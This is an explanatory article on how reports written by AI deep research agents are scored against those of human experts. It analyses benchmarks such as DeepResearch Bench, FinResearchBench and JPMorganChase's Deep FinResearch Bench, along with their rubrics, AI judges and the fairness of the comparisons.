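# How reports by AI research agents compare with reports by human experts

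## Deep research agents and the ways their reports are compared with experts' reports

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in February 2025, and Google, Perplexity and xAI offer others. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" in 5 to 30 minutes. Several research groups have since compared agents' reports with reports by human professionals, and they often find that people are still better at synthesis and analytical depth. The strength of that finding depends on each study's method, because the studies use different agents and scales and define "depth" differently.

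### How an agent produces a report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent that can take only three actions: search, fetch and stop. Suppose a town council wants to know whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent sends a query to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. It fetches the text of one of the pages, then searches or fetches again. When it stops, a language model writes the report from the council's question and the collected pages.

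Most working systems make a plan before starting this loop. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) treats planning as the foundation because it breaks the question into sub-questions. In this example, those might cover purchase price, running costs, winter range and the cost of chargers. The plan can change during the research. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks inside companies, adds new actions in each round to cover gaps in what it has found. OpenAI trained its agent on hard browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the agent learned to backtrack when necessary.

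Research agents often extract the relevant parts of web pages before writing, because a few dozen full pages would be too much text for the model to handle well. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran ten language models as agents in the same software. Google supplied the search results, a reading service turned pages into text, and a separate model, GPT-5, extracted the parts relevant to the agent's current goal. Each agent could take up to 1,000 turns. With this setup, the model that writes the report may never see a whole source. If the extractor leaves out a qualification on page two of a bus trial study, the writing model can't pass it on to the council.

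### From a report to a score

Long reports have no single right answer, so researchers mark them with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, has 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task. A report can pass or fail each criterion independently, and a human annotator chose each criterion's weight. Marking by hand is slow, so most studies use an AI judge, a language model that receives the report and applies the rubric. For example, the judge's prompt in *FinResearchBench II* (2026) contains the user's question, the report and a single criterion, and permits only the answer "Yes" or "No".

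For the bus report, an invented rubric and an invented set of answers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price of a diesel bus and an electric bus | 3 | Yes |
| Compares total costs over the buses' working lives | 4 | No |
| Explains under what conditions diesel would stay cheaper | 2 | No |
| Makes a recommendation | 1 | Yes |

The report earns 4 points out of 10, or 40%. If the judge had been more lenient on the second row, the score would have been 80%. The report would still earn 40% if both prices were wrong, because the first criterion only requires that prices appear. Wang and colleagues score completeness (whether the required analysis is present) separately from argument validity (whether that analysis is sound), and their judges have no access to the web.

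To check an AI judge, researchers have people mark some of the same reports. Raw agreement flatters the judge, since two graders who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In *RubricAtlas*, the first author marked 300 decisions without seeing the AI judges' answers and agreed with one judge on 74.3% of them, for a kappa of 0.49. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the observed agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

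Rank correlation is a coarser measure, of how closely two graders agree on the order of the agents. Kendall's tau takes every pair of agents, counts the pairs that both graders order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order differently, and divides by the total. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges and got a tau of 0.87, which for ten agents, or 45 pairs, corresponds to 42 pairs in agreement and 3 reversed. Spearman's correlation uses the size of the differences in rank. *DR-Arena*, an automated contest between agents, reached 0.94 against a leaderboard of human preferences, which with six agents is the value that a single swap between neighbours produces. A judge that marks every agent too harshly can still do well on either measure, because the order stays the same, and this matters a great deal when comparing agents with people.

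### Breadth, depth, consistency and synthesis

Breadth is the number of distinct aspects of a question that a report examines. *FinResearchBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures it by having a language model turn each report into a tree of arguments and evidence. Its "analysis width" score rises with the average number of branches per node. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) instead grades "comprehensiveness", meaning that the report covers all the required sections in suitable depth and includes the performance figures that matter in its sector. A report with many branches on trivial points could score well on analysis width but badly on comprehensiveness.

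Analytical depth is how far a report goes beyond description to causes, conditions, counterarguments and implications. Haque and colleagues use a similar definition and grade depth from poor to excellent, while Sun and colleagues count the levels of the tree. The two measures sometimes agree. For example, a bus report is deep by both if it traces lower running costs to cheap electricity, and the cheap electricity to a night tariff that may expire. But nested subheadings also add levels, even when they add no reasoning.

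Logical consistency means that a report's claims agree with one another and that its conclusions follow from its evidence. Some studies test only whether the claims agree. A criterion in *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system that generates rubrics for financial research, requires inputs, units, periods and results to be numerically consistent. A report can meet this criterion and still draw a conclusion that its numbers do not support. Haque and colleagues include consistency in "coherence", along with logical flow and cross-references. Yu and colleagues use consistency to mean agreement between a report and its sources.

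Synthesis means combining several sources into a conclusion that none of them states alone, and it is the hardest of the four to find in any scoring method. Yu and colleagues come closest to scoring it, because they emphasize reconciling sources that conflict. In a typical failure, an agent relies on the first page it found and ignores the disagreement. Sun and colleagues credit human experts with an advantage in "holistic understanding and synthesis", but the scores they cite first measure how well text and visuals work together and how many words appear under each subheading, not how well a report combines sources.

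### Three ways to make the comparison

The most direct design scores human and AI reports on one scale. Haque and colleagues collected 100 equity research reports, which analyse listed companies for investors, from two financial firms, and had agents write a report to match each one, on the same company and quarter and with a close date. Either side can score higher, but the scores alone do not explain the gap. The analysts may reason better or have better data, or the scale may suit the habits of their trade. Haque and colleagues also had a model extract the structure of each firm's reports and gave it to the agents as guidance. This removes differences of format, but it does so by making the agents follow the human format.

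Other researchers turn an expert's report into marking criteria and then mark only the agents. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), which did this with expert-written articles, found that the strongest agents met fewer than half of the criteria, and its abstract presents this as a substantial gap between agents and human experts. The result is weaker evidence of that gap than it appears, because the expert's own article should score close to 100% on criteria drawn from it, and no second expert's article was marked. There is reason to think a second expert would lose marks too. Wang and colleagues pooled the analytical questions that financial reports of the same type address, and found that a single report typically covered only 54% of them. A low score can therefore mean poor work or a different but equally defensible choice of what to discuss. The design is good at showing which parts of an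 expert's content an agent misses. The same caution applies where specialists write the criteria from scratch. *DRACO* (2026) finds expert-designed rubrics in most of the earlier benchmarks it reviews, but having an expert write a rubric does not show how an expert's report would score on it.

Finally, readers can choose between a human report and an AI report, ideally without knowing which is which. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes the usual protocol, though it uses a language model as the judge. The judge records a win, loss or tie, and the reports appear in random order to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. Because this method needs no rubric, the choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, but it can also reflect fluency, length and a confident tone. Readers who have not checked the sources have little way of telling which report is more accurate. A thorough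 review of one report also takes 30 to 60 minutes, even for evaluators at doctoral level, according to *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### DeepResearch Bench and the meaning of 50

The original DeepResearch Bench uses none of these three designs, though it is easy to mistake its scores for a comparison with people. It has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, and the people who proposed them hold doctorates or have more than five years of senior practice. Du and colleagues call the reports that agents produce "analyst-grade". Their scoring method, RACE, runs as follows:

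1. A judge model reads the task and sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For one market analysis of business software, *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) gives the weights as 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.
2. The judge writes detailed criteria under each heading, with weights of their own.
3. It scores two reports on every criterion, the one under test and a reference report on the same task.
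4. The weighted scores add up to a total for each report, and the final score is target / (target + reference).

Du and colleagues added the reference report because judges who saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. The score is therefore purely relative to the reference. A report with the same total as the reference scores 0.5, or 50 on the leaderboard's percentage scale. A score of 40 means that the report's total was two thirds of the reference's, and a score of 57 means that it was about a third higher than the reference's.

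Du and colleagues selected the references from reports by Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, Google's agent, as it stood in April 2025, so no person wrote them. *FS-Researcher* and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describe the references in the same way. The first published scores are consistent with this. Google's agent, with reports from the last days of April 2025, scored 48.88, about what one would expect of a system measured against itself. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and xAI's Grok 40.24.

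On 16 April 2026, the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard had Xiaoyi DeepResearch at 57.00 and Cellcog Max at 56.67, both clearly ahead of the Google agent of a year earlier. These scores don't show whether either agent had passed a competent analyst, because the benchmark contains no human reports, and one might score 45 or 75 on this scale. A score of 50 means a tie with the reference report, and the references vary between studies. *AgentDisCo* (2026) applies RACE to its own set of questions and uses its own agent's reports as references, so a 50 there means a tie with that agent. In May 2026 the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench* also replaced Gemini-2.5-Pro with GPT-5.5 as the judge and put the new scores on a separate leaderboard.

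Du and colleagues validated RACE against human judgments. On 50 of the tasks, three experts each scored the reports of four agents. RACE matched their combined preference in 71.33% of pairs, compared with 68.44% agreement among the experts themselves. When scores were averaged over all tasks, the four agents' RACE scores had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line) of 0.995 with the experts' scores. Within single tasks, the correlation averaged 0.60, even after the tasks where the experts were least consistent had been excluded. This is decent evidence that RACE can rank agents, but it doesn't show how RACE would score a report by a human, because every report came from an AI system.

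### What a fair comparison would hold equal

If the aim is to compare the skill of the writers, at least six things ought to be the same on both sides.

- The question. Experts have usually finished their reports before anyone thinks of a comparison. Sun and colleagues worked backwards, extracting the topic from each expert report and handing it to the agents. The expert has then answered exactly the question that the expert had in mind, while the agent has to guess at it from the topic.
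- Access to sources. Haque and colleagues point out that analysts draw on private channels and proprietary data. Agents run into dead links, blocked pages and formats they cannot read. The advantage can also go the other way, because an agent that works later may find newer facts, or the expert's own report. Wang and colleagues therefore set a cutoff date and barred their agents from using other institutions' research conclusions as evidence.
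- Time. An agent may take half an hour over what occupies an analyst for days. Someone deciding whether to commission an analyst will care about the finished products and not about equal hours, so a study has to be clear about which comparison it is making.
- Length. A longer report has more chances to meet a criterion, and readers may take bulk for thoroughness.
- Charts. A scale that rewards visuals counts against an agent that can only output text. When OpenAI launched its agent, embedded images were still a few weeks off.
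- The human author. "Human expert" can mean a leading analyst, an average one, or whoever's report was on sale. Haque and colleagues took theirs from a paid Yahoo Finance subscription, which lets others repeat the study but leaves out the research that investment banks reserve for clients. Several experts on each question would be better than one. Their scores would show how far professionals differ among themselves, and a gap between agents and experts is hard to interpret without knowing that spread.

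## FinResearchBench: twenty financial reports scored by the shape of their arguments

In July 2025 Sun and colleagues at the Chinese companies StepFun and FinStep published a study that scored expert and AI reports on one scale. The experts came first with 81.43 points out of 100. Google's Gemini scored 77.05, OpenAI's agent 72.03 and Cashcat Pro, which FinStep makes, 71.86. Sun and colleagues credited the experts with better synthesis, but in the study's table the experts' advantage over Gemini in charts is larger than their overall lead over it, and the measures of argument account for less than a point of that lead.

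### The agents, the topics and the ten scores

In the first of the study's two stages, a range of agents worked on 70 questions of seven types, such as analyses of a single stock, assessments of a new tariff's likely effects and morning summaries before trading opens. The types came from queries to FinStep's online service and account for over 95% of its traffic. Gemini, OpenAI's agent and Cashcat Pro did best and went on to the second stage.

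For that stage, Sun and colleagues collected 20 reports on single stocks and on sectors from institutions they describe only as reputable. Each of the three agents wrote a report on each topic, for a total of 80 including the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, judged the reports. Sun and colleagues name the agents by product without giving model versions, so the scores apply to these products as they stood in 2025.

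Each report received ten scores from 0 to 100, and its total is their plain average. Claude used a rubric to give six of the scores: how well text and visuals work together, professionalism, coherence, the quality of the analytical framework, logical consistency and clarity of viewpoint. Fixed formulas produced the other four. "Paragraph richness" depends on the number of words per subheading. Analysis width, analysis depth and information density are calculated from the report's tree of arguments and evidence, which Sun and colleagues call a logic tree.

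### Turning a report into a tree

The logic tree is based on an account of how professionals write. A writer splits a broad topic into independent sub-topics that together cover it, and keeps splitting until each one is narrow enough to look up. The writer then works up from the evidence to the main conclusion. Sun and colleagues reverse this process by having a language model pick out the claims and facts in a finished report, label each as an argument or as evidence, and place it beneath the claim it supports. A second model then checks whether the items beneath each argument support it.

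For the report on electric buses, a small tree might look like this:

- The council should buy electric buses (level 1)
  - Running costs will be lower (level 2)
    - Electricity will stay cheap (level 3)
      - The depot can charge at a night rate (level 4)
        - The supplier's published tariff (level 5, evidence)
      - The council's last five electricity bills (level 4, evidence)
  - The buses can cope with winter (level 2)
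    - Results of a trial in January (level 3, evidence)
  - The depot has room for chargers (level 2)
    - A site survey (level 3, evidence)

The width score depends on how many children an item has on average, a child being an item directly beneath another:

width = 33.33 × (average number of children − 1)

Sun and colleagues define this as an average over every item in the tree, but the published scores make sense only if the average leaves out items with nothing beneath them. Every item except the top one is the child of exactly one other item, so an average over all items would always be just below 1, and the width score would always be 0. In the bus tree, six items have children and there are nine children in all, so the average is 1.5 and the width score is 16.7.

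The depth score combines the deepest level of the tree with the average level of its leaves, the items that have nothing beneath them:

deepest-level score = 25 × (deepest level − 2)

leaf score = 40 × (average leaf level − 1.5)

depth = 0.4 × deepest-level score + 0.6 × leaf score

Both components, like width, are limited to the range 0 to 100. The bus tree has five levels, which gives 25 × 3 = 75. Its leaves are at levels 5, 4, 3 and 3, and their average of 3.75 gives 40 × 2.25 = 90. The depth score is therefore 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 90 = 84, about the same as the experts' average of 83.31.

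Running the formulas backwards shows how small the human leads were. Experts scored 55.77 for width and Gemini 51.00, which correspond to averages of 2.67 and 2.53 children. The difference is about one extra child for every seven items that have any. On depth, the experts led by 83.31 to 81.46. If those 1.85 points came entirely from the leaves, the experts' leaves lay 0.08 of a level deeper on average. If they came entirely from the deepest level, about four of the 20 expert reports went one level deeper than Gemini's report on the same topic. (These conversions assume that few reports hit the limits of 0 or 100.)

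### Where the 4.38 points come from

Because all ten dimensions have equal weight, a lead of ten points on one of them adds one point to the total. The experts' lead over Gemini breaks down as follows:

| Dimension | Scored by | Experts | Gemini | Effect on the experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and visuals working together | Claude | 100.00 | 46.87 | +5.31 |
| Paragraph richness | Formula | 99.96 | 84.25 | +1.57 |
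| Analysis width | Formula | 55.77 | 51.00 | +0.48 |
| Analysis depth | Formula | 83.31 | 81.46 | +0.19 |
| Logical consistency | Claude | 90.98 | 90.64 | +0.03 |
| Clarity of viewpoint | Claude | 99.76 | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Quality of the analytical framework | Claude | 85.24 | 85.80 | −0.06 |
| Information density | Formula | 46.15 | 47.66 | −0.15 |
| Professionalism | Claude | 77.29 | 88.13 | −1.08 |
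| Coherence | Claude | 75.85 | 94.93 | −1.91 |
| Total | | 81.43 | 77.05 | +4.38 |

The totals for the experts and all three agents equal the averages of their ten dimension scores. Visuals give the experts a 5.31-point advantage over Gemini, which is more than their whole lead. Section length gives them another 1.57 points. Its formula gives full marks for 500 to 1,000 words per subheading and about 84 for 300 or 1,300 words, so Gemini's sections were probably somewhat too short or too long. Width, depth and logical consistency together add 0.70 points. Without visuals, Gemini leads the experts, averaging 80.41 on the other nine dimensions to their 79.37.

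Only Gemini shows that reversal. With visuals left out, the experts still lead OpenAI's agent by 1.8 points and Cashcat Pro by 7.9. Cashcat Pro had the highest visuals score of the three agents, 75.00, but lost points on section length, professionalism and coherence.

The table may also be unfair to the experts in some places. Claude awarded the marks for professionalism and coherence, where the experts trail Gemini badly, and AI judges may prefer text that resembles their own. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI graders tend to rate AI-generated essays above human ones. Leaving out the measures of presentation (visuals, section length, professionalism and coherence) avoids most of these problems. On the other six dimensions, the experts average 76.87, Gemini 76.06, Cashcat Pro 75.33 and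 OpenAI's agent 75.17. The experts still lead on analysis, but only by 0.8 of a point over Gemini and 1.7 over the weakest agent.

### The advantage in charts

All 20 expert reports got full marks for visuals, giving an average of 100, while OpenAI's agent averaged 22.13. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, even in a small sample. It also reflects what the products could do at the time. Gemini would have tied with the experts overall if it had scored about 91 for visuals.

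Google has since closed part of this gap. Its *Bring your research to life with integrated visual reports*, from December 2025, announced custom images, charts and interactive simulations in Gemini's reports for Ultra subscribers. Google's *Deep Research Max* brought charts and infographics to the developer version in 2026. The score of 46.87 is therefore a poor guide to Gemini's visuals today.

Good charts remain difficult for AI systems, though. In *MM-ReportBench*, a November 2026 benchmark of business reports that combine text with charts, the best system scored 68.9 overall and human-written reports scored 92.3. Missing axis labels and unreadable legends were common. Gemini-2.5-Pro's text seemed to become more factual when its reports included charts, possibly because drawing a chart forces a model to check its data.

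### Whether the experts led in synthesis

A report can have better charts without better synthesis. An analyst could get full marks for visuals and paragraph richness, the scores that Sun and colleagues cite first, by taking all the figures from one source, plotting them well and writing 600 words under each subheading. The narrow leads in width, depth and logical consistency, which they cite second, are more relevant, but none of these scores involves checking whether a report combined its sources. The formulas take no account of where a claim came from, so a conclusion that reconciles three conflicting forecasts adds one item to the tree, just as a sentence copied from a press release does.

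An empty subheading can raise the depth score without adding any reasoning. Suppose the writer inserts the heading "Financial considerations" in the bus tree, between the recommendation and the claim about running costs. If the extracting model keeps this heading as an item, the leaves lie at levels 6, 5, 3 and 3, both components reach their limit of 100, and the depth score rises from 84 to 100. A false claim also adds as much depth as a true one. The second model checks whether arguments have support, which could catch some bad reasoning, but its results do not enter the formulas for width or depth.

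School essays are a useful test of how far structure and content can vary independently. Inoshita and colleagues compared 1,375 essays by middle- and high-school students with 1,000 essays on the same two topics by AI models, mostly of the GPT-4 generation or older. They used a model to extract the claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals from each essay, and calculated a depth score from these. The score rises with the levels of reasoning and with the number and share of counterarguments that the writer answers. Students averaged 5.09 and the AI models 5.16, with no significant difference.

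The claims themselves differed much more. Inoshita and colleagues measured how far each claim was in meaning from the five most similar claims in the collection. The average distance was 0.170 for students and 0.037 for AI, which means the ideas in the AI essays were far more common. Uncommon ideas aren't necessarily good, and student essays are very different from equity research. But the result shows that two groups of writers can match in structural depth and still differ greatly in what they say.

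### How accurate the trees are

A small lead in width or depth also means little unless the extracted trees are accurate. To test the extraction, Sun and colleagues ran their own automated writing method on user queries, which produced a tree for each query and then a report from that tree. The extracting model then tried to recover the tree from the report. To score similarity on each measure, they divided the difference between the two trees' values by the larger value and subtracted the result from 1. Over 100 pairs, similarity averaged 0.85 for depth, 0.76 for width and 0.54 for the number of items.

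A depth similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a typical error of 15%. For a tree with an average depth of 3.75, that is more than half a level, around seven times the experts' lead of 0.08 over Gemini. The typical width error is about 0.6 of a child node, and the experts' lead was 0.14. Averaging over 20 reports partly cancels random errors, but errors of this size would still leave an uncertainty in depth of roughly a sixth of a level, twice the experts' lead, and an uncertainty in width at least as large as their lead.

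Some of the errors were systematic. Trees with fewer than 25 items averaged 37 after extraction, and trees with 50 or more averaged 48. The extraction adds items to small arguments and drops items from large ones, which hides part of any real difference between reports. This affects information density most directly, since that score depends heavily on the number of items. A difference in length between the experts' and the agents' reports could also distort the comparison, because the error changes with length.

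The test's biggest gap is that all 100 reports came from an AI system that writes by building a tree. Analysts may put a premise in a footnote, leave an obvious step unstated or make an argument with a table, and the extraction could well be worse at recovering such arguments. If it misses implicit steps, it understates the experts' depth. The choice of extracting model may matter too. When Inoshita and colleagues repeated their essay analysis with three different models, the scores for how unusual an essay's structure was had an average correlation of only 0.23 between models.

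Sun and colleagues report no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests either. With only 20 topics, the experts' entire lead on depth could come from two reports that each beat Gemini's by 18.5 points, with the other 18 pairs tied.

### The case for scoring structure

Still, there are good reasons to try to score an argument's structure. A judge who reads a 10,000-word report and gives it a single mark may be responding to fluency or confidence, and nobody can reconstruct why the judge chose that mark. With a tree, a reader who doubts a depth score can look at the branches and point to the one that shouldn't be there. Once the tree exists, the formulas also treat every report alike, and a bare assertion produces a shorter branch than a claim backed by a chain of reasons that ends in a fact.

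*A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (Stahl, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that argument structure carries some information about quality. Specialists in language education annotated 1,320 German school essays for both. A model trained to predict the overall quality scores reached an agreement of 0.648 with the specialists, on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. Adding what other models had learned about argument structure raised this to 0.686, a statistically significant gain. Human graders reached 0.746, so structure closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the human graders.

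That supports the general idea more than it supports the particular formulas in FinResearchBench. The annotations that Stahl and colleagues used distinguish a thesis from a premise and a concession from an example, so they are much more informative than a count of levels. Agreement on one aspect of quality, how coherent and well connected an essay's points are, fell from 0.575 to 0.546 when all the structural information was included.

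The experts' leads in the financial scores are small but consistent. The experts beat all three agents on width, depth and logical consistency, winning all nine comparisons. These comparisons overlap, since they all use the same 20 expert reports, and any quirk in how the model extracted the trees from those reports would affect all nine. Still, the experts probably built slightly fuller arguments than the agents did in 2025.

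### What FinResearchBench II changed

In July 2026 a StepFun team that included Sun replaced the logic tree with yes-or-no criteria in *FinResearchBench II*. The team took 104 questions that people had put to a financial research service in February and March 2026, and collected a report on each question from each of ten commercial agents. Language models read these 1,040 reports and drafted 14,450 criteria. The team kept a criterion only if three judge models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) all agreed on whether each of the ten reports on a question met it, which left 3,687. It then dropped any criterion that every agent met or every agent failed, which left 2,600.

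This makes the scores much more reproducible. The team also checked its judges against people, which Sun and colleagues had not done for the scores in 2025. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each marked a sample of 4,052 decisions. The average kappa between a judge model and an analyst was 0.69, compared with 0.62 between two analysts. On the final criteria, Kimi, a Chinese agent, came first with 58.58%. Doubao scored 53.50%, Gemini 53.31%, ChatGPT 46.69% and Perplexity 22.23%.

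However, the new version has no human reports, and its criteria would be poorly suited to scoring them. The criteria come from what the ten agents wrote, so they are unlikely to include a consideration that only an analyst would think of. The team also discarded 31 criteria that the judges agreed every agent had failed. Those might have revealed weaknesses that all the agents share.

Requiring unanimity probably removes criteria about depth at a higher rate than others. When one model marked the same reports three times, it changed its answer on 10.04% of the criteria about insight and on 6.85% of those about following instructions. Different judges are likely to disagree more about insight too, which would leave a rubric that favours things that are easy to verify. Wang and colleagues, also at StepFun, later returned to drawing criteria from analysts' reports. By then, Haque and colleagues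 had scored professional reports directly against agents' reports, with a sample five times as large.

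## Deep FinResearch Bench: equity analysts at two firms against four agents

Deep FinResearch Bench, published by Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase in April 2026, found that analysts had a clear lead over AI agents in analytical depth at one firm and almost none at the other. On a scale from 1 to 4, analysts at "Firm A" averaged 3.73, while Gemini, the best of the four agents, averaged 3.00. At "Firm B", the analysts averaged 2.28 and the best agent 2.24. Gemini's 3.00 is also well above Firm B's 2.28, although both firms' reports cover the same companies. The size of the experts' lead therefore depends heavily on which experts are included in a study.

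### The agents' instructions

The 100 professional reports cover 25 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Firm B sells market intelligence and is not well known among global financial institutions. The four agents, all 2025 products, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Perplexity's agent and OpenAI's agent, which runs on the o3 model.

The prompts copied the structure of each firm's reports. For example, an Apple report that OpenAI's agent wrote in June 2025 opens with ratings of Apple's "economic moat" (its protection from competitors) and its use of capital, and later has a section on what optimists and pessimists think of the stock. The agents included nearly all the requested sections, so missing sections explain little of the gap.

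The agents wrote their reports after the professional ones had come out, and sometimes after the company had announced its actual earnings. Haque and colleagues therefore told the agents in the prompt to use and cite only information available by the publication date of the matching professional report. In a check of 100 AI reports, nearly all the citations complied.

That check can't rule out leaks, because a page with an early date may contain later information. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for material on 393 resolved forecasting questions, using its date filter to exclude anything newer than the question. A third of the 38,879 pages they fetched still contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue to the answer. One 2016 article about North Korean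 missiles had a box of related articles that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a filter because nothing in the search enforces it. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes another leak, in which a model has already learned in training about the period it is supposed to forecast. Both leaks would help the agents' forecasts much more than their writing, so Deep FinResearch Bench may understate any human lead in forecasting.

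### The four grades

GPT-5 graded each report as Poor (1), Fair (2), Good (3) or Excellent (4) on four dimensions. Its prompts include ceilings that override its general impression of a report:

| Dimension | What earns a high grade | Example of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | All expected sections, with measures specific to the sector | Fair, if two or more core sector measures are missing |
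| Coherence | One connected argument, with text and tables in agreement | Fair, if an unresolved contradiction remains |
| Assumption quality | Explicit, specific and justified inputs to the forecasts | Fair, if there is no sensitivity or scenario analysis |
| Analytical depth | Causes, quantified forecasts, counterpoints and implications for investors | Good, if there is no quantified sensitivity or scenario analysis |

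A sensitivity analysis changes one input to see how much the result changes, and a scenario analysis works through a different future, such as a recession. A report on a bank is rated only Fair for depth if it attributes higher interest income to higher yields and explains no further. To be rated Excellent, it has to show, for example, that the bank's estimated value falls from $50 to $44 a share if loan losses rise by half a percentage point.

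### Two firms and two very different leads

| Dimension | Firm A | Best agent, Firm A's format | Firm B | Best agent, Firm B's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 2.73 | 2.09 (Gemini) | 2.00 | 1.80 (Gemini) |
| Coherence | 3.00 | 2.20 (Gemini, Perplexity) | 1.92 | 1.44 (Perplexity) |
| Assumption quality | 1.91 | 2.00 (Gemini) | 1.64 | 1.80 (Gemini) |
| Analytical depth | 3.73 | 3.00 (Gemini) | 2.28 | 2.24 (Perplexity) |
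| Overall | 2.84 | 2.30 (Gemini) | 1.96 | 1.78 (Gemini) |

(Firm A's overall score here is the plain average of its four grades.)

Overall, the human analysts lead by 0.54 at Firm A and 0.18 at Firm B. Coherence is the only dimension on which both firms' analysts are well ahead, and Gemini beats both firms on assumptions. In depth, the two firms are 1.45 apart, twice the gap between Firm A and Gemini. Haque and colleagues would have found a decisive human win in depth if they had bought only Firm A's reports, and a tie if they had bought only Firm B's.

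Gemini's depth score falls from 3.00 to 2.12 when it uses Firm B's format instead of Firm A's for the same companies and quarters. Part of Firm A's advantage over Firm B may therefore come from what its house style requires, and a prompt can give an agent many of the same requirements.

The rubric also favours Firm A. GPT-5's list of expected sections for comprehensiveness includes bull and bear arguments, the economic moat and capital allocation, which are all headings in the Apple report that OpenAI's agent wrote in Firm A's format. A report in another house style can lose marks for leaving out these sections. The depth prompt has no such list, so the list can't directly explain why Firm B's analysts scored so much lower in depth.

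Haque and colleagues don't state how many reports each of these scores covers, but the decimals suggest likely numbers. The grades are whole numbers, so an average over 25 reports is always a multiple of 0.04, as all four of Firm B's scores are. Firm A's scores are not, but they exactly match averages over 11 reports, and the scores of the Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity agents in Firm A's format fit averages over 10 or 11. If these are the true sample sizes, Gemini's lead over Firm A on assumptions and Firm B's lead in depth each amount to one grade on one report. Firm A's lead in depth amounts to eight grades over 11 reports, which is harder to attribute to chance.

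### What the analysts included and the agents left out

The appendix sets passages from professional and agent reports side by side, and the most obvious difference is that the professional ones are more specific. An analyst's table for Apple forecasts iPhone unit sales, iPhone revenue and total revenue. The agent's table has total revenue and an operating margin, which would suit almost any company. According to Haque and colleagues, the agents used the same generic template throughout and left out the measures that matter in particular industries, such as same-store sales for a retailer or net interest margin for a bank.

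Analysts also built their forecasts from the bottom up, by product and by quarter, while the agents forecast annual totals for the whole company. The detail lets an analyst adjust for news about a single product, which is hard to do in a model that contains only total revenue. For example, one professional report added $10 billion to an earlier estimate because the US had lifted its ban on sales of the H20 chip to China.

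In another example, the analyst and the agent both start from a chip company's data center revenue, which had reached $39.1 billion. The analyst connects that growth to a rise in gross margin from 57% to 75% over two years, projects a margin of 74% for 2027, and concludes that the stock is fairly priced if the higher margin lasts. The agent attributes the good quarter to the data center business and gives a target margin of 72–75% based on a shift to higher-value products. The agent has most of the same facts but doesn't use them to judge whether the stock is worth its price.

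The agents also contradicted themselves. One report assumed revenue would grow 8% a year, but its own table had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, or about 10% a year. Another based its valuation on operating margins of 32–34% and then forecast margins above 35%. Haque and colleagues found hardly any such problems in the professional reports. They suspect that agents research the sections in parallel and never reconcile them.

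Leaving out scenario analysis may have affected the agents' scores more than any other omission. For one company, the professional report estimated a value of $175 a share if regulators damaged its search business and $266 if it kept its dominance. The agent's report gave a single target of $210. Under the rubric, a report without scenarios can't score above Fair for assumptions or get Excellent for depth or comprehensiveness. These three limits come from the same omission, so they aren't separate signs of weaker analysis.

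Quantified scenarios could even account for the whole gap in depth at Firm A. Gemini averaged exactly 3.00, as it would if all its reports were graded Good, the highest grade a report can get without quantified scenarios. Firm A averaged 3.73, so at least 73% of its grades were Excellent. Thinking through alternative futures is part of an analyst's skill, but a client can also ask for it in one sentence. An explicit request for bull and bear valuations might have closed some of the gap, though the agent would still need a model good enough to make those valuations meaningful.

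A small test with a different task favoured the AI systems. CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (2025) compares six models with the analyst consensus on the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of three companies. With detailed prompts, some models beat the analysts on specificity and depth, and Gemini's deep research mode came first. Better prompting improved the models' performance by up to 40%. Three companies are too few for a general conclusion, and all were market favourites, chosen to see whether AI would find risks that analysts had missed. The task also requires no forecasts by product and no valuation, so a model can do well without the skills that Gemini lacked in the JPMorganChase study.

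### Whether GPT-5 can grade analysts

Haque and colleagues compared three possible judges with human experts. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 80% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on only 31%, so the choice of judge could have greatly changed the results. Sun and colleagues had used an earlier Claude model as their judge without comparing it with experts.

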